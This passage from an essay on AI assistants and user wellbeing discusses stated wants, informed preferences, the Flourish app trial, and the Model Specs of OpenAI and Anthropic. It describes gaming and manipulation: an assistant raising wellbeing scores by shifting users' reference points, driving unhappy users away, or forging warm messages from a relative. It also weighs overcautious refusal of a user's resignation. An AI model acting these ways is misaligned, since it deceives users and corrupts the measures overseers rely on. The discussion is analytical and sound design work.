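These problems become more serious when a system is trained to raise the score. In Prati and Senik's equation, an assistant can raise reported satisfaction either by increasing latent satisfaction or by lowering *k*. Suppose the accountant's latent satisfaction is 8, *k* is 2 and she reports 6. If the assistant reminds her every morning of people with worse lives until *k* falls to 0, she will report 8, as she would if her life had improved by two points. On the treadmill theory, she really would be more satisfied. On the rescaling theory, she would only be rating her life more generously. On either theory, the woman who wants cleaning work might give her highest rating if nobody told her about evening classes.

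Doctors have improved patients' ratings of a procedure by adding discomfort to it. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman ran a trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a random half of the patients, doctors left the tube in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. As the cold-water experiment would suggest, the patients given the extra minute remembered the whole procedure as less bad. The aim was to make people more willing to return for another examination, which might well be good for them. But an assistant trained to improve how people remember their conversations with it could learn to end every one pleasantly, however little it had helped.

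An assistant could also raise the score by asking people how they are when they are likely to be in a good mood, or by driving unhappy users away. If 50 users rate their lives at 7 and 10 rate theirs at 4, the average is 6.5. If the 10 unhappy users leave, it rises to 7. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

Developers can make wellbeing scores harder to manipulate by having an independent group ask the questions at random times, following up with people who leave, and checking things that don't depend on self-report, such as whether someone still has a job. These checks would catch an assistant that only improves people's answers, but not one that improves their feelings by giving them false beliefs.

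### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is an argument against making feelings the only aim. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know you were in it. If only feelings mattered, you should plug in for life. Nozick thought most people would refuse because they want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to live in contact with reality.

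One reply is that people refuse for irrelevant reasons, such as fear that the machine will break down. Another is that they dislike giving up the life they have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story, asking people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave for their real life. Many chose to stay, which suggests that contact with reality did not matter to them above all. Hedonists can also say that wanting a real life doesn't make it better for us, since people knowingly choose less happiness for many reasons.

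These replies make refusal weaker evidence than Nozick supposed, but the argument can be made without asking anyone to choose. Suppose two people feel exactly the same throughout their lives, but one has friends who love her and the other has friends who despise her and hide it perfectly. Neither has to leave anything behind, and there is no machine that could break down. Most people would probably still say that the first life is better for the person living it, while a hedonist has to say that the two are equally good.

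Switching to life satisfaction doesn't solve the problem, because the deceived person would give the same score. Suppose the accountant has fallen out with her sister. An assistant could help her write an apology, or it could send her warm messages in her sister's name. If she never found out, the forgery might score higher on both affect and life satisfaction, because it is quicker and her sister can't refuse it. Feelings may still matter, but an assistant needs some other aim or limit as well. Kahneman and colleagues recommend experienced utility only where people have separately decided that pleasure and pain are what matter, as they might with a medical procedure.

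### A trial of a wellbeing app

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an AI app designed to improve wellbeing. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them and suggests activities, such as listing three good things or complimenting someone. The app ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to go on a waiting list.

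The table gives the average change in each group. The last column divides the difference between those changes by the SD at the start.

| Outcome | App | Waiting list | Difference in favour of app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings (0–36) | +0.45 | −1.27 | 0.26 SD |
| Negative feelings (0–36) | −0.55 | −0.50 | 0.01 SD (not significant) |
| Loneliness (3–9) | −0.48 | −0.20 | 0.17 SD |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | +0.47 | +0.07 | 0.19 SD |
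| Resilience (6–30) | +0.64 | −0.31 | 0.21 SD |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | −0.24 | −1.74 | 0.25 SD |
| Flourishing (8–56) | +0.33 | −0.63 | 0.15 SD |

Cachia and colleagues report an advantage of 0.33 SD in positive feelings at week six, but the app group had started slightly ahead. After subtracting that head start, about three-quarters of the advantage arose because the waiting-list group got worse during the term. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. If the app had no effect at all, chance would produce results as large as each of the significant ones between 2% and 5% of the time. With this many outcomes, one or two of the significant results could easily be flukes.

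Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third researcher, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three researchers, who recruited the students and collected the data, declare no conflict of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, which limits how far commercial interests could have shaped the results.

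The waiting list is a bigger problem because students with the app knew they were getting help, and expecting to feel better may have led some to report that they did. When Luettgau and colleagues compared AI advice with AI conversation about hobbies, they found no detectable difference in wellbeing weeks later. Flourish might also have shown a smaller benefit if it had been compared with an ordinary chatbot. Listing good things every day could also change how people answer questions about positive feelings, even if the feelings stayed the same.

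The trial suggests that an assistant built to raise measured wellbeing can achieve small gains over six weeks, including in people's sense of belonging. No group received an assistant that simply carries out requests, so the trial doesn't show which kind does more good.

### Slow feedback, privacy and other people

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call on developers to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. The main technical difficulty they discuss is *credit assignment*, or working out which of an assistant's many replies led to a result that appeared weeks later. If the accountant is happier in June, the cause might be a conversation in March, another in April, or something unrelated to the assistant, such as the weather.

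They suggest three kinds of training signal. The easiest method is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty instead of reassuring them too quickly. A harder method is to train another model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest is to wait and compare whole series of conversations by whether people ended up with less regret. The easier signals arrive sooner but measure wellbeing less directly, so a system can score well on them without helping anyone.

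Small effects make waiting more expensive still. To detect a difference of 0.05 SD between two versions of an assistant with the usual 80% reliability, a developer would need

2 × (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 6,300 people

in each group, all of whom answered the follow-up. For one user the signal is hopelessly faint. If life satisfaction has an SD of 2 points, 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point, and she can answer only in whole numbers. Developers could therefore learn what helps people on average long before an assistant could learn what helps her.

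Measuring wellbeing better also requires more information about people. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a wellbeing mode could watch for rising distress, lost sleep, trouble at work or growing dependence on the assistant. Few people would want a company to keep such a record, and an employer or insurer might pay for it. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and that companies already train on engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. But collecting less also limits what researchers can measure. The Flourish researchers chose not to collect usage data from the app, partly to protect students' privacy, and had to rely on students' own reports of their use.

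Finally, a user's wellbeing score leaves out the effects on other people. Suppose the accountant and her sister share the care of their mother, and an assistant helps the accountant hand over her share. Her life satisfaction rises by half a point and her sister's falls by a whole point. An assistant that measures only its user's wellbeing would count this as a success. Competition creates the same problem on a larger scale. If 50 people apply for one job and all of them use the assistant, it can't help one of them get the job without the other 49 missing out.

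Including other people's wellbeing would mean measuring people who never agreed to use the assistant and comparing their scores with the user's. Two equally satisfied sisters may give different scores, one a 6 and the other a 7. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, interviewed people at length about how they answer life satisfaction questions, and concluded that researchers should not take the numbers at face value. Averaging over thousands of people in a randomised trial removes many of these individual differences in how people use the scale, but an assistant deciding between two sisters has only their two scores.

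## Rules that combine the three targets

Suppose the accountant wants to keep her house in Leeds but earn more. She asks an assistant to help her get a job in Manchester that pays £12,000 a year more than her present one. The journey would take 80 minutes each way instead of 20, which adds two hours a day, or 440 hours over 220 working days. If she keeps £5,500 of the rise after tax and train fares, the job pays her

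£5,500 / 440 hours = £12.50

for each extra hour of travel. What should the assistant do?

### One request, three targets

| Target | What the assistant does | What it needs to know | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated want | Applies for the Manchester job | That this is the job she meant | She has a job she regrets and has given up her old one |
| Informed preference | Tells her about the £12.50 an hour, asks again and acts on her answer | Accurate figures, and which facts matter to her | Wrong or one-sided facts put her off a job that would have suited her |
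| Measured wellbeing | Looks for better-paid work nearer home | How pay and travel affect people like her, and for how long | She misses a promotion she wanted, perhaps without finding out why |

The assistant can serve her stated want just by reading her request carefully and perhaps asking a question. To inform her, it needs a train timetable, a tax calculator and some idea of what she cares about. To predict her wellbeing, it needs studies that follow people for years and compare them with similar people who didn't take such jobs.

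Even good studies might not settle what is best for her. Suppose they showed that taking a job like this lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 points on average, and that the effect varies between people with an SD of 0.5 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, zero is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 SDs above the average, so the job would raise life satisfaction for about 42% of people. An assistant that steered everyone away from these jobs would raise average satisfaction but give those 42% bad advice.

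Some of these mistakes are also easier for her to discover than others. She can see if the assistant applies for the wrong job, but if it leaves the Manchester job out of her search results without telling her, she may never know there was a decision to make.

### Telling her, then doing as she asks

One way to combine the targets is to obey but inform. The assistant works out the £12.50, checks whether the firm lets people work from home, tells her what it found, and applies if she still wants the job.

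OpenAI's rules for its own models come close to this. In October 2026, the company reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement because their instructions will not cover every situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation and describes it as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this broader aim with following instructions word for word.

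The passages most relevant to the accountant appear in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026). OpenAI tells GPT (the Spec's new name for the model) to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, GPT can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But if GPT merely expects the user to come to a certain decision later, it must not act as though the user had already reached it. OpenAI's reason is that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own.

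Under these rules, GPT can use a guess about her informed preference to decide what to tell her, but it should still act on what she says she wants. It should mention the commute and then apply for the Manchester job. It should not apply to firms in Leeds just because it expects her to come round to them.

GPT also should not leave out the commute to please the accountant. Newsroom America reports that users can ask it to argue for a particular view, but that it should not adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. If she writes that she is thrilled about Manchester, she has not asked for a one-sided answer.

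It is less clear how hard GPT should press the point. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples are too obvious to teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The angry email is easy because most people would be glad of a chance to reconsider, but sensible people disagree about long commutes. If GPT mentions the travel time only once, in the fourth paragraph of a long reply, she may miss it, but by the third reminder it is nagging her. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so GPT may not handle her request as the Spec prescribes.

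Anthropic describes what it wants from Claude in a constitution, which it also uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* says that Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and that it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the document explains the reasons behind Anthropic's intentions. Mowshowitz contrasts this focus on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks OpenAI's October changes may have widened the gap. For instance, OpenAI removed sections about loving humanity and being curious, which it described as style guidance.

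A rule is easier to check, because anyone who reads the conversation can see whether the assistant mentioned the commute and then did as the accountant asked. Good judgement is harder to check but could help in cases that no rule covers, such as how often to bring up the commute. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. It also wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so people using a specialised assistant can't assume that the published document describes it.

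### Pausing before steps that are hard to undo

An assistant could also obey unless the stakes are high and the step is irreversible. This rule works better when applied to each step than to a whole request. The accountant can withdraw a job application with a short email, but if she resigns from her Leeds firm and then changes her mind, the firm may already have replaced her.

Suppose that 5% of steps of either kind are mistakes, and that asking "Are you sure?" catches half of them. A mistaken application costs £50 to put right and a mistaken resignation costs £10,000. On average, asking saves

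application: 0.05 × 0.5 × £50 = £1.25

resignation: 0.05 × 0.5 × £10,000 = £250.

If each question takes £10 worth of her time and patience, the assistant should ask before sending the resignation but not before sending the application.

Refusing to send the resignation is harder to justify. If refusing prevented every mistake, it would save an average of £500 per request (0.05 × £10,000). But it would also obstruct the 95% of people who were right to resign, and if starting the new job late cost each of them £1,000, the average cost would be £950 per request. On these figures, refusing would do more good than harm only if more than about 9% of resignations were mistakes. The case for refusing is stronger when a mistake could kill someone or when the harm would fall on other people.

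OpenAI already sells agents that work partly in this way. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", which run all the time, each on its own computer. Users give a dot goals, decide what it may do on its own, and can write custom rules for it. OpenAI adds a separate check before the dot acts. The accountant could let a dot search and apply for jobs, but require her approval before it contacts her current employer.

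Her own rules protect her only against dangers she has thought of. Under the Spec, GPT should also control the side effects of its actions and tell users about them, but Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has moved this principle to a level that users can override. According to an AI model he consulted, the change would make no practical difference because users could already do much the same, but he still regrets it.

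This rule misses harms that build up slowly, such as the accountant's commute. No single journey is irreversible or would make the assistant pause, and she could give up the job on any morning, but after five years she will have spent 2,200 extra hours travelling. Dependence on an assistant can build up in the same way, one letter at a time. To catch slow harms, the assistant could agree with her in advance to ask how the job is going after three months and again after a year, when the salary is no longer new.

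### Letting people ask for a challenge

People could also choose in advance how much they want an assistant to challenge them. Anderson and colleagues, who want companies to offer an optional wellbeing mode, suggest three roles. A concierge does the task, a collaborator thinks it through with the user, and a coach challenges her when it matters.

For the accountant, the concierge would send the application. The collaborator would help her weigh the pay against the hours. The coach might remind her that in March she said she wanted more evenings with her friends, and ask how Manchester fits with that. The coach would have to give a brief reason based on her own goals or on evidence, and she could overrule it or switch to another role. Anderson and colleagues would keep immediate preferences as the target for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can usually judge the result at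 once.

They compare such an assistant to a parent who refuses a child's requests for sweets, a therapist who questions a client's story, and a mentor who doesn't praise every idea. The mentor is the best model for an assistant because a mentor advises an adult, who can ignore the advice, while a parent can withhold the sweets.

Anderson and colleagues think a company could not create this mode just by writing new instructions for an existing model, because a model trained to win approval would keep slipping back into agreement. This is plausible, since users may be able to undo an instruction to be challenging as easily as one to be friendly.

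The proposal contains no new data. It relies on the trials of flattery and of GPT-4o's advice, and on press reports of people whose delusions grew over days or weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Those reports show that serious harm can happen, but not how often. None of this evidence comes from a test of a wellbeing mode, so the claim that one would do better is only an argument.

Testing the mode would be difficult because people choose whether to use it, and those who turn on a coach may already be taking good care of themselves. A company could get round this by inviting a random half of its users to try the mode and then comparing everyone it invited with everyone it didn't. But suppose one invited person in five turns the mode on, and it raises their wellbeing by 0.05 SD. The invited group as a whole then gains only 0.01 SD, and detecting that reliably would take

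2 × (2.8 / 0.01)² ≈ 157,000 people

in each group. This is 25 times as many as if everyone who was invited used the mode. The largest AI companies have enough users for such a trial, but few universities could run one without their help.

An optional mode also does nothing for people who don't choose it. Bob, who enjoys his conspiracy videos, has no reason to ask for a coach who would question them.

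### Obeying each person and auditing the results

A company could instead let the assistant obey in each conversation and check how its users fare over the long run. Suppose it randomly gives some users a version that mentions travel time before applying for a job, and others a version that doesn't. A year later, an independent group surveys people from both groups who agreed to take part. If those who heard about travel time are better off, the company makes that version the standard. The company then uses measured wellbeing to design the assistant, but the assistant still does what each user asks.

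This suits wellbeing scores, which are more reliable for large groups than for one person, but it has drawbacks. The accountant's answers will help later users, but not her. The company will also probably have replaced the model by the time the results arrive, so audits would be most useful for design choices that carry over to the next model, such as whether to mention the commute at all.

The company would also have to keep the audit scores out of the assistant's training, to avoid rewarding tricks that only raise the score.

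Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) present a broader version of this idea in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training AI on people's immediate preferences while neglecting the later consequences. They observe that evidence about long-term effects usually arrives after a model has been built, and rarely influences how developers train the next one. Training on written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution, makes developers less dependent on ratings. But Denton and colleagues think developers who use such methods still mostly judge single answers rather than how months of use affect someone.

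They would also look at more than happiness. Their four areas of wellbeing are thinking skills, relationships, feelings, and a person's sense of identity and control over her life. If the accountant lets an assistant write all her letters to clients for a year, she may be just as satisfied as before but worse at writing them. An audit of life satisfaction alone would miss the decline.

Denton and colleagues review existing research and add no new data. Some of the evidence they cite directly shows change over time, such as a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. They also report a possible benefit, that AI companions may reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate number of social ties. Other claims are more speculative, such as the idea that people who get answers on demand will learn less and so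 add less to what society knows. They attribute these effects to how people use AI as well as to how it is trained. They make a reasonable case that immediate ratings miss important effects, but no one has tested whether training on long-term results would prevent the harm.

The two proposals also differ in scope. Anderson and colleagues would leave the standard assistant unchanged and add an optional mode. Denton and colleagues would change how developers train and evaluate models for everyone, and would count effects on workplaces, communities and shared knowledge. Denton and colleagues don't want one fixed idea of long-term welfare to replace people's immediate preferences, but they leave open how to balance the two.

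### Who decides what counts as better off?

For every rule, someone must decide which facts the assistant mentions, which steps it treats as serious, or what an audit measures. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want users and communities to make more of these decisions. They argue that most work on AI safety has focused on what systems should avoid, which leaves a wide range of behaviour that is neither harmful nor very helpful. Sending the accountant's application without mentioning the commute would fall into that range.

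They want developers to aim at flourishing as well, which for them includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. But they don't want developers to define flourishing for everyone. One person may want an assistant that simply follows instructions, and another may want one that holds her to her long-term goals. They call this consented guidance if she authorises it, and technocratic imposition if someone else sets the goals for her. They would also spread oversight among many institutions, so that no single company or authority decides what a good life is.

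Anderson and colleagues would let the accountant choose a coach mode, but the company would still train it towards outcomes such as less regret. Laukkonen and colleagues would give her and her communities more say in choosing the outcomes. Their approach makes it harder for a company to impose its values, but relies more on people's existing goals, which poverty, addiction or an earlier AI system may have shaped.

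Laukkonen and colleagues also expect that aiming at flourishing would prevent faults such as flattery, so developers would not have to correct them one by one. They draw an analogy with psychology, where methods for building people's strengths have also reduced symptoms of mental illness. The studies they cite are about people, so it is a hypothesis that AI training would work in a similar way.

Companies have a financial reason to choose measures that make heavy use look healthy. Suppose the accountant takes the Manchester job. She used to talk to her assistant for 10 minutes a day. Now she talks to it for an hour on the train and rates it more highly because it keeps her company, but her life satisfaction has fallen from 7 to 6. A company that treated use and ratings as signs of wellbeing would count her as a success.

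Something similar happened with recommendation systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see. Denton and colleagues recount that companies first designed them to win clicks, views and likes. When these proved a poor guide to people's long-term interests, companies began to aim for "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the platform. Anderson and colleagues see the same pressure on AI companies, because usage-based pricing and retention targets reward more conversation even when less would be better for the user.

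A wellbeing measure should be able to count someone as a success even if they stop using the product. If the assistant finds the accountant a good job and she cancels her subscription, the measure should show that she is better off. That requires surveying former users, which a company has little commercial reason to do.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what they train each mode to achieve, test how readily it agrees and disagrees with people, publish the results, and repeat the tests after major updates. They recognise that even when a mode is optional, its name and whether it is the default can influence people. More people would probably choose the obedient mode if the company called it "Standard" and the other one "Strict".

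Companies already measure some of these things. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatgPT responds to people in distress, and that replies falling short of the behaviour it wanted became 65–80% less common. OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance on the model. The replies seem to have improved, but OpenAI chose the standard for judging them, and better replies don't by themselves show that users were doing better months later.

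OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can help shape. In an earlier project, it asked members of the public to rank different answers and compared their rankings with those of an AI model told to apply the Spec. The two mostly agreed when GPT-5 did the ranking. But OpenAI notes that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec itself.

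Asking the public which answer looks best also brings back the problem of early ratings. People might prefer the answer in which the AI cheerfully applies for the Manchester job, but they won't have to commute on the 6.50 train. A company deciding how much its AI should say about the commute could also ask people who took such jobs two years ago, including those who have since left.
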